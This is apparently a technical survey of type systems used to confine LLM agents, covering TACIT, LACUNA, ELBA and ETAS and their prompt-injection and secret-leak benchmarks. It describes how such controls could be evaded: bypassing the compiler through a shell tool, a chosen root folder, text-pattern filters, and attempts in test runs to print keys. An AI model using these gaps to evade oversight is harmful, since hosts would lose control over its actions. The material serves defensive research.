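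This example is adapted from *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (Pham, Bračevac and colleagues, 2026). A `^` without braces means that a value may hold any capability.

```scala
def start(files: Filesystem^, web: Network^): Unit =
  def perform(job: () ->{web} Unit) = job()
  perform(() => web.send("hello"))
  perform(() => web.send(files.read("keys.txt")))   // error
```

The first function passed to `perform` uses only `web`. The second has the capture set {web, files}, which is larger than {web}. The compiler therefore rejects the program before it can read the keys.

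A capture set on a function arrow works like a latent effect, and a program can use a function with a smaller set wherever it expects one with a larger set. The entries are program variables instead of labels such as `write out`. Two open files have different names, so a type can allow one and exclude the other. But the capture set `{f}` covers everything that the file capability `f` can do. If `f` has methods for both reading and deleting, a function that reads the file has the same capture set as one that deletes it.

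When an object wraps a capability, the object's type names that capability. For example, a logger that writes to the file `out` has the type `Logger^{out}`, and the compiler treats the logger as a capability too. Helpers such as `retry` need no effect variable, for the same reason as in Effekt.

Capture checking adds little to compile time. When Xu, Bračevac and colleagues compiled Scala's standard library with it in *What's in the Box* (2025), the check took less than 15% of the total compilation time. However, the Scala project describes capture checking as "still highly experimental and unstable".

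Pham and colleagues proved type and effect safety for a small core language with capture sets and checked the proof by machine in Lean. Full Scala is much larger, and a library can still give a function the wrong type. One of their examples is `Try`, a standard class that runs some code and catches and stores any exception. Its old type marked the stored result as pure, but a program can later rethrow the stored exception, and throwing is an effect with its own capability.

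Plain capture sets couldn't express the right type for `Try`, which has to keep the exception capabilities and drop the rest. Pham and colleagues therefore sorted capabilities into categories that a type can select or exclude. If all mail capabilities belonged to one category, a host could allow anything except mail, which Koka's rows can't express directly.

### Why a capability can't leave its block

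TACIT's library gives out file access through this function:

```scala
def requestFileSystem[T](root: String)
    (op: FileSystem^ => T)(using IOCapability): T
```

It creates a `FileSystem` capability for the folder `root`, passes it to the block `op` and returns the block's result. The last parameter, `IOCapability`, is a general permission for input and output that the compiler normally fills in. A pure function can't use this permission, so it can't open a file system.

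Suppose a program tries to keep the capability for later:

```scala
val later = requestFileSystem("/data"): fs =>
  () => fs.access("notes.txt").read()
later()
```

1. The inner function uses `fs`, so its type is `() ->{fs} String`.
2. The block returns this function, so `T` would have to be `() ->{fs} String`.
3. But `T` has to make sense outside the block, where there is no variable called `fs`.
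4. No choice of `T` works, so the compiler rejects the program.

This is close to the argument for `runST`, with the variable `fs` in place of the state label s. The block can return the text of `notes.txt`, because a plain string holds no capability. It can't return an open file, since each file handle captures the file system it came from. In one of the recorded runs, an agent tried to return a list of file handles from the block, and the compiler rejected the code.

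The compiler also rejected some harmless code. One agent wrote a helper that printed the first lines of a file but declared its parameter as `FileEntry` instead of `FileEntry^`. Without the `^`, the type describes a value with no capabilities, so the helper couldn't accept a real file handle. To fix the error, the agent had to know to add the `^`.

### How TACIT runs a program

TACIT is an MCP server, so an existing agent can use it like any other tool:

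1. The agent sends a Scala snippet as the argument of a tool call.
2. The server adds code that makes the capability library available.
3. The compiler checks the snippet. If it finds an error, nothing runs and the agent gets the error message.
4. If the snippet passes, an interactive Scala session runs it and returns the output to the agent.

A session can keep definitions from one snippet to the next. The compiler checks each new snippet against them, but the new snippet still can't use a capability from an earlier block.

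Step 3 needs more than capture checking, because ordinary Scala has ways to hide a capability from the compiler. A type cast could change a function's type from `String ->{f} Unit` to `String -> Unit`, much as `unsafePerformIO` removes `IO` in Haskell. Reflection, which looks up methods by name while the program runs, could reach code that the checker never examined. Scala's *Safe Mode* describes a restricted form of the language that forbids unchecked casts, reflection and several similar features, and limits which global objects a program can use.

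Scala 3.8.3 introduced safe mode on March 31, 2026, according to *New policy for contributing to the Scala language*, a post on the language's forum. That month, according to the README for lampepfl's *TACIT*, the project's server still searched each snippet for forbidden patterns and had yet to move to the compiler's safe mode. This is a weaker arrangement, because a text search is easier to evade than a type checker. Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that even the compiler's version needs a further soundness argument. The existing machine-checked proofs cover the base type system, but nobody has yet proved all of safe mode's guarantees.

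The README also recommends disabling the agent's built-in tools for files, the shell and the web. An agent that can still call its built-in shell tool can bypass the compiler.

### What the compiler leaves to run time

| Question | Decided by |
|---|---|
| Does this code use a file-system capability? | compiler |
| Can a capability leave its block? | compiler |
| Is this path inside `root`? | library, at run time |
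| Is this host or command on the block's list? | library, at run time |

A snippet that opens `/work/repo` and then requests a file in `/home` still compiles. The library checks the path at run time and throws an exception only when the program makes that request. It checks network access and external commands the same way, and the compiler can't restrict what an allowed command does once it starts.

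A host that wants to keep an agent within a permitted footprint faces a more serious gap, because the agent writes the call to `requestFileSystem` and so chooses `root`. The function's type allows any string, including `"/"`, and the README's configuration options include a list of protected paths but no list of permitted roots. The agent also writes the lists of network hosts and commands. These requests limit what the rest of the block can do, which helps guard against mistakes, but the host has to add its own rule about what an agent may request.

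The standard file capability is also broad. The repository assistant could do its job like this:

```scala
requestFileSystem("/work") {
  val todos = grepRecursive("/work/repo", "TODO", "*.py")
  access("/work/out/report.txt").write(todos.mkString("\n"))
}
```

The compiler would also accept `access("/work/repo/main.py").delete()` in the same block. File handles have methods to read, write, append and delete, so the capture set is the same for {read repo, write out} as for permission to change everything in `/work`.

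A host can do better by defining its own capabilities. In their design for an agent that compares contracts, Odersky and colleagues put a document database and one output file in an object called `Environment`. The same idea works for the assistant:

```scala
object Environment:
  val repo: RepoReader   = RepoReader("/work/repo")
  val out:  ReportWriter = ReportWriter("/work/out")
```

Suppose both classes are capabilities, `RepoReader` can only read and `ReportWriter` can only write. The host can then ask for a program of type

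```scala
() ->{Environment.repo, Environment.out} Unit
```

This Scala type expresses the assistant's permitted footprint. A program that calls `requestFileSystem` doesn't fit the type, because it also needs `IOCapability`. A program that sends mail doesn't fit either, as long as the mail function requires a capability. The two classes still have to check paths at run time, but the agent no longer chooses the folders.

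### Code that the compiler takes on trust

Libraries sometimes need features that safe mode forbids. An author can mark a module `@assumeSafe`, which lets safe code call it even though the compiler hasn't applied safe mode's restrictions to it. `Trustworthy` modules in Safe Haskell are the counterpart. VirtusLab's *Safe Scala* points out that an agent can't apply the mark to its own code, since that would let it bypass the restrictions.

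Scala's documentation gives two examples. The first is a cache that stores a function's results in a mutable table. Its author has to verify that the table contains only earlier results and that the function always returns the same result for the same input. The second is a mail module that shows the user each message and asks for confirmation before sending it, though the compiler doesn't verify that it asks. A companion mark, `@rejectSafe`, hides selected parts of a trusted module from safe code.

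### Keeping secrets from the model

For agents that have to both read and send, TACIT has a wrapper for secret data:

```scala
trait Classified[+T]:
  def map[U](op: T -> U): Classified[U]
```

When a program reads a protected file, it gets a `Classified[String]`. To work on the text, it has to pass a function to `map`, and the thin arrow (`->`) in the parameter's type means the function must be pure. The function can trim the text or count the words, but it can't print, write a file or use the network. `map` then wraps the result in `Classified` again. In one run, an agent tried to print a GitHub key from inside `map`. The compiler rejected the code because the printing capability "cannot flow into capture set {}".

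If the agent prints the wrapper, it sees only `Classified(****)`, while the user sees the contents on a separate channel. The agent can also have a trusted local model summarize a secret document, and the summary comes back wrapped.

A program could leak a secret by throwing an exception with the secret in its error message. Requiring a capability for every possible division by zero or memory failure would be impractical, so TACIT catches exceptions at run time, and the library can wrap them like other secret data. Odersky and colleagues don't try to prevent leaks through timing. For instance, a program could reveal a little of a secret by running longer when the secret starts with "A".

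### Did secrets leak?

To test the wrapper, Odersky and colleagues made a sample Scala project with a folder of API keys, a database and confidential documents. They combined 12 ordinary user tasks with 10 prompt injections, giving 120 trials. In another 11 trials the user was the attacker, asking for secrets directly or pretending to have authority, for example as a system administrator changing passwords in an emergency. Each model ran all 131 trials both with and without the wrapper.

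| Model | Trials | Leaks with wrapper | Leaks without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 120 injections | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 malicious users | 0 | 2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 120 injections | 0 | 3 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 11 malicious users | 0 | 8 |

The wrapper didn't stop the agents from doing their work. Sonnet completed 99.2% of the user tasks with it and 83.3% without it, and MiniMax completed 90.0% and 88.3%. Odersky and colleagues suspect that Sonnet's improvement is an artefact of their setup. Sonnet often ran out of turns or time, and it sometimes stopped to warn the user when it noticed an injection.

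However, the test counts a trial as secure if no secret appears in the agent's output, even if the agent writes outside its footprint. An agent that deleted half the project but revealed no keys would have had a perfect security score. So the result is good evidence for the wrapper, but little evidence about whether TACIT keeps an agent's changes within permitted folders.

They also ran TACIT on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tools return text containing planted instructions. It has four domains, and the comparison is with CaMeL, a 2025 defence by Debenedetti and colleagues that tracks untrusted data at run time in a custom Python interpreter. The percentages are completed user tasks:

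| Model | System | Banking | Workspace | Slack | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | CaMeL | 52.8% | 53.8% | 48.6% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | TACIT | 56.9% | 50.5% | 40.0% | 64.3% |
| o4-mini-high | CaMeL | 62.5% | 81.4% | 68.6% | 74.3% |
| o4-mini-high | TACIT | 59.0% | 52.9% | 47.6% | 68.6% |

Odersky and colleagues call the two systems comparable. That seems generous for o4-mini-high, whose completion rate with TACIT was 29 percentage points lower on workspace tasks and 21 points lower on Slack tasks.

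With TACIT, each model faced 963 attacks, and only one attack was scored as successful, against o4-mini-high. The user had asked to book a hotel whose reviews included a recommendation for a different hotel, planted by the attacker. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews, including the planted recommendation. AgentDojo counts this attack as successful if the other hotel's name appears in the output. Odersky and colleagues reasonably blame the scoring, since the user was allowed to see public reviews.

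It's less clear how much capabilities contributed to this success. In the AgentDojo version of TACIT, most tools that return untrusted text wrap it in `Classified`, so the agent's main model never reads the planted instructions. A separate model processes the text and can only return text.

The tools that act on the world have looser types. The published signatures of `sendMoney` and `sendEmail` mention no capability, and Odersky and colleagues tell the agent in the prompt that side effects inside `map` run immediately. If nothing else tracks these tools, the compiler would treat a function that sends money as pure. The low number of successful attacks would then be mainly due to hiding the attacker's text.

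### The cost of writing typed code

Odersky and colleagues tested whether agents do worse when they have to write Scala that a strict compiler accepts. They compared TACIT with ordinary tool calling on τ²-bench, which simulates customer-service conversations, and SWE-bench Lite, which has 300 real GitHub issues. For τ²-bench, they averaged ten runs per task.

| Benchmark | Model | Ordinary tools | TACIT |
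|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, airline | gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% | 45.2% |
| τ²-bench, airline | MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% | 61.0% |
| τ²-bench, airline | DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% | 58.6% |
| τ²-bench, retail | gpt-oss-120b | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| τ²-bench, retail | MiniMax M2.5 | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| τ²-bench, retail | DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| SWE-bench Lite | MiniMax M2.5 | 43.3% | 41.7% |

TACIT did slightly better in every τ²-bench comparison but solved five fewer issues on SWE-bench Lite. Odersky and colleagues attribute the gains to structured results and helpful compiler errors, and the small loss to coding tasks that suit a shell better.

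On τ²-bench, between 0.32% and 7.93% of snippets needed a retry, depending on the model and domain, and those snippets averaged 1.06 to 1.39 retries. Compiling a snippet took under a second once the compiler had warmed up. Many of the errors were unrelated to capabilities. For example, agents failed to account for the special meaning of the dollar sign in Scala's formatted strings.

The τ²-bench results are evidence about typed Scala in general more than about capabilities. As printed, the tool for cancelling a booking takes a reservation number and returns a reservation, with no capability in its type. SWE-bench Lite is the better test of capability tracking, because the agents in it used TACIT's own file and command functions.

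### LACUNA

TACIT checks programs that arrive from outside. In LACUNA, a developer writes `agent[T](task)` at a point where a program needs a value of type `T`, with the task in plain English. When the running program reaches the call:

1. It sends the model the task, the expected type, the surrounding source code and a list of the variables and parameters available there.
2. The model writes some Scala code.
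3. The compiler checks that code as though the developer had written it at that point in the program.
4. If the code passes, it runs and produces a value of type `T`. Otherwise the model gets the errors and tries again, up to a limit, after which the call throws an exception.

A rejected snippet doesn't run at all. *LACUNA* illustrates this with a program that has a variable `balance`, set to 100, and asks for an `Int`:

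```scala
agent[Int]("subtract 50 and return the new balance")

// the model writes:
balance -= 50
s"remaining: $balance"
```

The last line produces text instead of an integer, so the compiler rejects both lines and the balance is still 100. Python would have changed the balance before any error appeared.

An accepted snippet can still fail halfway. It might write a file and then divide by zero, or write a file and then reach another `agent` call for which the model never produces acceptable code. LACUNA doesn't undo the write in either case.

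With capture checking switched on, the variables in scope are also the agent's permissions. Here is how a host might use this for the repository assistant, with the two classes from before:

```scala
def writeReport(repo: RepoReader^, out: ReportWriter^): String =
  agent("list the TODO comments and save them as report.txt")
```

The model's code can use `repo`, `out` and any global definitions, but not other local variables from the code that called `writeReport`. If no mail capability is available, the code can't send mail, even if the model follows an injected instruction to do so. Because the result is a plain `String`, the code can't return a function that captures `repo`. The developer decides what is in scope, so LACUNA avoids the problem of an agent choosing its own `root`.

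Safe mode matters here too, because without it a snippet can use reflection or start an external process while holding no capability. *LACUNA* recommends that developers turn on safe mode, and otherwise treat the model's code as ordinary untrusted code.

A model can also write its own `agent` calls for smaller parts of a task. For example, inside `map`, a program can call a trusted local model that reads secret text and writes code suited to it. The hosted model that planned the work never sees the text, and the local model's code must still be pure.

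### How LACUNA performed

LACUNA's developers first tested the checker without a model, on about 400 combinations of host code and snippets. It accepted the valid snippets and rejected the invalid ones.

*LACUNA* also tests its agent on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 hard research questions about a fixed collection of documents. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 27.1% correctly, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 26.2% and GPT-5.4 mini 9.2%. With DeepSeek, the compiler rejected 8.6% of the code snippets. Questions needed an average of 0.7 retries, and about two-thirds needed none. *LACUNA* concludes that the checks don't reduce accuracy, but the test doesn't show this because it doesn't include the same agent writing unchecked code.

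There is a comparison on τ²-bench, where LACUNA did noticeably worse than ordinary tool calling:

| Tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, tool calling | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, LACUNA | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, tool calling | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, LACUNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 80.9% | 58.8% | 52.6% | 43.9% |
| Airline | 75.5% | 70.0% | 56.0% | 38.0% |
| Telecom | 100.0% | 88.6% | 15.8% | 14.9% |
| Telecom workflow | 95.4% | 83.3% | 21.1% | 24.6% |
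| All 392 tasks | 90.0% | 76.0% | 33.2% | 29.1% |

The DeepSeek result differs from tool calling by 14 percentage points, or about 55 tasks, although *LACUNA* describes it as "on par". Each task had only one trial, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

Rejections were also more common than in TACIT's tests. The compiler rejected 22.4% of DeepSeek's retail snippets, and each retail task needed 7.1 retries on average. For Gemini, the share of rejected snippets ranged from 3.2% on retail to 89% on telecom. Rejected code does no harm, but an agent can't complete its tasks if it can't write code that the compiler accepts.

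TACIT's much better results on the same benchmark may come from its less ambitious design. Its model keeps an ordinary tool-calling loop and writes Scala only as an argument to a tool call, whereas LACUNA also carries the conversation from turn to turn in program variables. The two tests used different models and settings, though, so we can't tell whether the design explains the difference.

On AgentDojo, LACUNA completed more user tasks than TACIT in seven of the eight combinations of model and domain. It also let through more attacks, 7 of 949 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1 of 949 with o4-mini-high. Its developers note that capture checking can't stop a model from misusing a capability that the task needs. For instance, if the task includes sending an email, an injected instruction might change the recipient to the attacker without changing the email's type.

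## Can a custom effect type in Haskell confine an agent?

Haskell has no capture sets, but programmers can define types that allow fewer effects than `IO`. Timothy Zhou, Loris D'Antoni and Nadia Polikarpova use such types to confine agents in ELBA, the system they present in *Language-Based Agent Control*. A developer chooses a type, and ELBA runs the model's program only if the program has that type.

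A custom effect type in Haskell can confine an agent as tightly as the type allows. But ELBA's most impressive test result depends mainly on run-time checks, which stopped the agent from completing many of its tasks.

### From a calculator to a bibliography

A developer calls the model with `agent defs prompt :: T`. Here `defs` lists the functions that the model's program may use, `prompt` is the task in English and `T` is the required type. The simplest case is a calculator:

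```haskell
agent defs "What is 15% of 2,400?" :: Int
```

ELBA prompts the model for a single Haskell expression, such as `quot (2400 * 15) 100`. If the expression fails the type check, the model can try again, as in LACUNA. An expression of type `Int` cannot perform input or output, provided that it cannot call `unsafePerformIO`.

A bibliography agent needs effects to find papers on a topic and write their details to a file. `IO ()` would allow every other effect too, so the agent must produce a program of type `BibIO ()`, much as GHC's guide restricts a plugin to `RIO`.

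`BibIO` has three permitted operations. A simplified interface of this kind, with invented names, might be:

```haskell
searchWeb  :: String -> BibIO String
lookupDBLP :: String -> BibIO (Trusted Citation)
writeBib   :: Trusted Citation -> BibIO ()
```

DBLP is a public database of computer science papers. A type like `BibIO` typically wraps an `IO` computation, and its library keeps the wrapper private. The model's program can combine the three operations with `bind`, but it cannot turn its own `IO` computations into `BibIO` ones. In the notation of effect systems, `BibIO ()` is the type `nothing` with a fixed set of three effects.

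The set of effects is fixed because Haskell's type checker has only the name `BibIO` to work with. An effect system can compute the union of two effect sets, but `bind` can't join a `BibIO` computation to one from another restricted type. A developer whose agent needs both has to write a third type or a conversion.

### Controlling what the agent writes

`BibIO` restricts which operations the agent can use, and `Trusted` restricts the data it can write. The library doesn't export the constructor for `Trusted`, so a program can get a trusted value only from the approved DBLP functions. This program fails the check:

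```haskell
do text <- searchWeb "effect systems"
   writeBib text        -- error: text is a String
```

The model also can't write a citation from memory, because that would be an ordinary string too. So a `BibIO` program can write only data from DBLP to disk.

ELBA's developers tested this on 100 tasks, each to compile a bibliography on a computer science topic. They counted a citation as hallucinated if its authors, year or DOI (a permanent identifier) were wrong. An ordinary agent with a web search tool hallucinated 19 of 1,002 citations, and ELBA hallucinated none of 925. Both used Claude Sonnet 5. The ordinary agent used about four times as many model calls and 65 times as many input tokens as ELBA.

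The test fits the type well, since copying from a database prevents wrong details. It doesn't measure whether the citations were relevant, and an agent can still choose the wrong paper. If DBLP has the wrong year, `Trusted` will preserve it.

### Agents that call other agents

The model's program can call a further model, and ELBA has it do so whenever the next step depends on data that the program has just read. Slightly simplified, the function is:

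```haskell
subagent :: String -> String -> a
```

The first string contains instructions and the second contains data. The sub-agent has the same list of permitted functions as its parent, but it can't see the parent's variables or code. Here is a call inside a `BibIO` program:

```haskell
do text  <- searchWeb "effect systems"
   title <- subagent "Pick the most relevant title" text :: BibIO String
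   entry <- lookupDBLP title
   writeBib entry
```

The sub-agent inherits `BibIO` because `bind` needs a `BibIO` computation at each step. If the parent asked for an `IO String` instead, the program wouldn't compile. If it asked for a plain `String`, the sub-agent's code couldn't use any of the three operations. So a sub-agent can't have any effects that its parent lacks, however deeply the calls are nested.

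But calling a model is also an effect, and the type doesn't show it. A call to `subagent` that returns a plain `String` looks like a pure expression, yet it sends the data to a model and might return a different answer each time. In the formal version of ELBA, the model is a fixed function from prompts to programs, and ELBA's developers suggest saving the answers where repeatability matters. Saving answers wouldn't help a user who wants to hide the data from the company that runs the model. TACIT's `Classified` wrapper addresses that case.

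### Files and `RIO`

For file access, ELBA has its own version of `RIO`:

```haskell
evalRIO  :: String -> RIO a -> IO a
(//)     :: Path -> String -> Path
readRIO  :: Path -> RIO String
writeRIO :: Path -> String -> RIO ()
ls       :: Path -> RIO [Path]
```

A `Path` is a capability for a folder or file. The function `evalRIO` takes the name of a root folder and runs a computation with a capability for that folder. The operator `//` narrows a capability, so if `root` is a capability for a folder, `root // "input.txt"` is a capability for one file in it. Programs can't make a `Path` from a string alone.

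| Expression | Result |
|---|---|
| `readRIO (root // "input.txt")` | reads the file |
| `readRIO "/etc/passwd"` | the compiler rejects it, because a string isn't a `Path` |
| `readRIO (root // "../../etc/passwd")` | compiles, but `//` fails at run time |

The third check has to happen at run time because `//` follows symbolic links, which may lead anywhere on the disk. By the time the check runs, the program may already have written other files.

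The agent can't give itself a new root. A call to `evalRIO` has an `IO` type, so a program of type `RIO ()` can't run it as one of its steps. This avoids the problem in TACIT, where the agent chooses the root.

But anyone who holds a `Path` can both read and write there. For the repository assistant, a capability for the repository would allow it to overwrite the source code. The host could use two types of path instead:

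```haskell
readRepo :: RepoPath -> ReportIO String
writeOut :: OutPath -> String -> ReportIO ()
```

If these are the only operations for `ReportIO`, the type `ReportIO ()` expresses the permitted footprint {read repo, write out}.

The type of `evalRIO` also lacks the quantifier `∀s`, which keeps references inside `runST`. As printed, it lets a computation return a `Path`, and the types don't prevent a later computation with a different root from using it. ELBA's developers say that being able to accept and return capabilities is an advantage over operating-system sandboxes, which confine a process to a fixed set of folders, but they see the two defences as complementary.

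They are more critical of permission rules that match the text of shell commands. In March 2026, a regression caused Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to check only the first part of a compound command against its list of forbidden commands. `RIO` avoids this kind of mistake because it never interprets commands.

### What the guarantee covers

The informal guarantee is that adding agent calls to a program doesn't weaken anything that its type system enforced before. Appendix B of *Language-Based Agent Control* makes this precise for any suitable host language L. A trace is the sequence of tool calls with observable side effects in one run, and traces(e) is the set of traces that the program e can produce. A statement P about such sets is a type system property for the type T if

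```
⊢ e : T   implies   P(traces(e))      for every program e in L
```

For `BibIO ()`, P could be "every disk write contains only data from DBLP". The theorem is that every type system property for L also holds when programs can contain agent calls.

The proof replaces each agent call with ordinary code in L that queries the model, type-checks the answer and evaluates it if it passes. The resulting program has the same type and traces as the original but is written entirely in L, so P holds for it. Since the model's answer may contain further agent calls, each call has a limit on how many levels of calls can be nested inside it, and a call with a limit of zero returns nothing. The proof is by induction on this limit. It holds whatever programs the model writes, so it covers a malicious model as well as a careless one.

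The theorem only carries over properties that L already has. It doesn't show that `BibIO` has the property its developer wants, because that depends on the library. If the library exported the constructor for `Trusted` by mistake, the theorem would still be true, but the agent could write anything.

The surrounding code also has to be in Haskell. Then P covers the developer's code as well as the model's, so a developer who tries to pass a model's plain text to `writeBib` gets a type error too. If the rest of the application is in Python, the guarantee covers only the Haskell part. ELBA's own tests had this limit because they used AgentDojo, which is written in Python. The Haskell code sent requests to a separate process, and the types couldn't check what the tools there did.

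### Tests against CaMeL

ELBA's developers compared it with CaMeL on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, which involve messages and web pages. The 21 user tasks and five attacker goals give 105 combinations. CaMeL's main model writes its whole program before it sees any data, whereas an ELBA agent can read some data and then write more code.

The policies in this test come from LIO, an existing Haskell library for tracking information flow. Each computation has a label that records where its data came from, and reading a web page lowers the computation's trust level to that of the page. If the computation then tries an action that needs more trust, LIO throws an error at run time. The effect type only ensures that every action goes through LIO's checks, so the results are mostly evidence about those checks and the policies.

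These are the numbers of user tasks completed out of 21 when there was no attack:

| Model | ELBA, with policies | CaMeL, with policies | ELBA, without | CaMeL, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | 5 | 18 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 | 6 | 16 | 16 |
| GPT 5.4 | 10 | 5 | 16 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8 | 4 | 14 | 13 |

With policies on, ELBA completed nearly twice as many tasks as CaMeL. It did so under attack too, completing 571 of 1,260 across all models and three styles of attack, against CaMeL's 303. But the two systems enforced different policies, so part of the gap may come from how strict each set was. Without policies or attacks, the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

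ELBA took about three times as long as CaMeL, mainly because it makes more model calls. The models had little trouble writing typed Haskell. Runs averaged 0.13 retries, and a model exceeded the retry limit in only 7 of 2,688 runs.

Neither system let any attack succeed, even with its policies off, so this test can't show that the policies improve safety. ELBA's developers therefore ran a worst-case test, in which any sub-agent that met a planted instruction carried it out. They ran the 105 combinations seven times, giving 735 runs per model for each setting:

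| Model | Injections resisted, with policies | Injections resisted, without | Tasks completed, with policies | Tasks completed, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 735 | 425 | 351 | 523 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 735 | 460 | 312 | 557 |
| GPT 5.4 | 735 | 670 | 290 | 256 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 735 | 540 | 294 | 494 |

With policies on, ELBA resisted every injection. AgentDojo's automatic scoring had counted a few of these runs as successful attacks because the agent opened a particular web address. The developers reviewed them by hand and found no violations. (They give the number as 28 in one place and 29 in another.)

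With policies on, the three Claude models completed between 33% and 44% fewer tasks. The row for GPT 5.4 shows more tasks completed with policies on, but this is probably an error. The appendix gives its completion rate as 46.0% with policies and 75.9% without, which would be about 338 and 558 tasks. It also gives a different figure for injections resisted without policies, 84.5% instead of 91%.

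The developers argue that this strict defence is still useful as a filter, since a user would only need to approve the actions it blocks. That seems right, but the agent completed fewer than half the tasks, so the user could have to approve actions quite often.

### Compared with the Scala systems

TACIT is the easiest of the three systems to add to an existing agent, because the agent only has to submit Scala snippets. ELBA and LACUNA put the agent call inside a typed program, so the surrounding application must be written in Haskell for ELBA or Scala for LACUNA. LACUNA also adds a new operation to the Scala compiler, while ELBA uses established Haskell features. But Scala's capture sets let a host single out one file without defining a new effect type. Odersky and colleagues note that Haskell has no built-in equivalent, and that imitating one would mean encoding resource tokens in the types.

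## Can effect types control the order of actions and cover simulated ones?

A permitted footprint can stop the repository assistant from writing at all, but it can't make the assistant ask first. Suppose the host adds an operation `ask`, which puts a question to the user and returns true or false. These two programs have the same effects, {ask, write_out}:

```
if ask "Save the report?" then write_out ("report.txt", t) else ()

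let u = write_out ("report.txt", t) in
ask "Was it all right to save the report?"
```

A set has no order, so a check that looks only at the set can't accept one program and reject the other.

Handlers leave another gap, because an operation disappears from the effect row once a handler catches it. The row then accurately describes what reaches the disk, but it omits the operations the program attempted and the handler caught, which a host also needs when auditing a dry run.

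ETAS, the agent language by Tan and colleagues, closes both gaps by recording a program's requests separately from the effects that reach the host. Its types can guarantee that a program requests approval before it writes, but the host has to check at run time that the user gave it.

### Effects that keep their order

Under the six typing rules from earlier, the checker takes the union of effect sets both when one expression runs after another and when only one of two branches runs. Gordon (2018), in *Polymorphic Iterable Sequential Effect Systems*, calls such effect systems commutative. Java's checked exceptions are an example, since a `throws` clause doesn't record which exception might come first.

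To track order, an effect system needs one operator for doing one action and then another, and a different operator for doing one action or another. Gordon calls such systems sequential and finds examples from as early as 1993. Some check that a program takes and releases locks in the right order. Gordon also defines a general algebraic structure for these systems and shows how to use it, in most cases, to derive the effect of a loop that runs any number of times.

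*Sequential Effect Systems with Control Operators*, also from 2018, describes effect systems for handlers as having only limited support for reasoning about the order of actions.

### Request summaries

The judgement in ETAS has an extra part at the end:

Γ ⊢ e : τ ! ε ▷ A

The set ε limits which operations can reach the host, as before. The request summary A is a regular expression describing every sequence of requests that e might make, including requests that a handler catches. In these expressions, 1 means no requests, A ; B means A followed by B, A ⊔ B means A or B, and A* means A repeated zero or more times.

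| Code | Effects | Request summary |
|---|---|---|
| a value | ∅ | 1 |
| `perform op v` | {op} | op |
| `let x = e₁ in e₂` | ε₁ ∪ ε₂ | A₁ ; A₂ |
| `if v then e₁ else e₂` | ε₁ ∪ ε₂ | A₁ ⊔ A₂ |

A function's type lists both its requests and its effects on the arrow, so calling the function adds both. For a recursive function, the checker needs a summary that also covers the recursive calls. The summary can be very loose, such as "any operations in any order".

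The main example in Tan and colleagues is a function called `apply`. It asks for approval of a patch (a set of edits to a repository) and applies the patch if the answer is yes. Here it is in the notation used so far, with g for the operation `Approval.request` and w for `Repo.apply`:

```
apply = λp.
  let ok = perform Approval.request p in       ! {g}      ▷  g
  if ok then perform Repo.apply p else ()      ! {w}      ▷  1 ⊔ w

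whole body                                     ! {g, w}   ▷  g ; (1 ⊔ w)
```

The summary on the last line shows that `apply` requests approval and then either stops or makes one write request.

### Checking the approval rule

A developer states a rule about order as a trace contract:

```
ApprovedApply  =  Approval.request >> Repo.apply
```

This requires an approval request at some point before any write request. It also forbids every operation that it doesn't mention, though the developer can permit more of them with extra clauses. The compiler translates the contract into another regular expression:

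P  =  1 ⊔ g ; (g ⊔ w)*

A program may make no requests at all, or it may request approval and then make any mixture of the two requests.

The compiler then turns P into a finite automaton, which reads requests one at a time and remembers only its current state:

| Current state | State after g | State after w |
|---|---|---|
| start | asked | violated |
| asked | asked | asked |
| violated | violated | violated |

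The compiler checks a program by finding which states the automaton could be in after each complete sequence in the summary. Both the summary and the contract have finitely many states, so this search ends even if the summary describes infinitely many sequences. No request leads out of `violated`, so a sequence that ends in any other state has obeyed the contract throughout. The result therefore also holds if the host stops the program halfway.

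The check has three possible outcomes:

| Summary | Possible sequences | Final states | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| g ; (1 ⊔ w) | g, gw | asked | proved |
| w ; g | wg | violated | rejected |
| (g ; w) ⊔ (w ; g) | gw, wg | asked, violated | left to a runtime monitor |

The monitor is the same automaton, now run on the program's actual requests. If the next request would lead to `violated`, the monitor blocks it and the program ends with an error.

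A check on effect sets rejects a program it cannot verify, whereas a check on a trace contract lets the program start under a monitor. This allows some harmless programs to run that would otherwise be rejected, but the monitor may stop a program partway through its work. A host could avoid such interruptions by accepting only programs whose contracts the compiler has proved.

### Two edits that the effect set misses

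Suppose someone edits `apply` so that it writes first:

```
let u = perform Repo.apply p in
perform Approval.request p
```

The effects are still {g, w}, but the summary is now w ; g, so the compiler rejects the program.

Another edit adds a rehearsal. `DryRun` is a handler that answers `Repo.apply` without changing the repository:

```
let u  = with DryRun handle (perform Repo.apply p) in
let ok = perform Approval.request p in
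if ok then perform Repo.apply p else ()
```

The effects are again {g, w}, but the program now requests a write before it requests approval. ETAS applies the contract to a request before looking for a handler. The summary is (1 ⊔ w) ; g ; (1 ⊔ w), which allows both good and bad sequences. Under the formal rules, the program starts with a monitor, which stops it at the rehearsal.

This is stricter than some developers would like. A user might want to preview a patch before approving it, and Tan and colleagues cite a complaint that Aider, a coding tool, couldn't show its proposed changes in dry-run mode. To allow previews under ApprovedApply, a developer could define a separate operation for them and permit it in the contract.

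### Auditing a dry run

While a program runs, ETAS keeps a record that distinguishes between requesting an operation, handling it locally, carrying it out on the host and denying it. If the user approves the patch, the record for the write looks like this:

| How `apply` runs | Entries for `Repo.apply` |
|---|---|
| on the real repository | requested, carried out |
| under `DryRun` | requested, handled |

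An auditor can see that both runs tried to write and that only one of them did.

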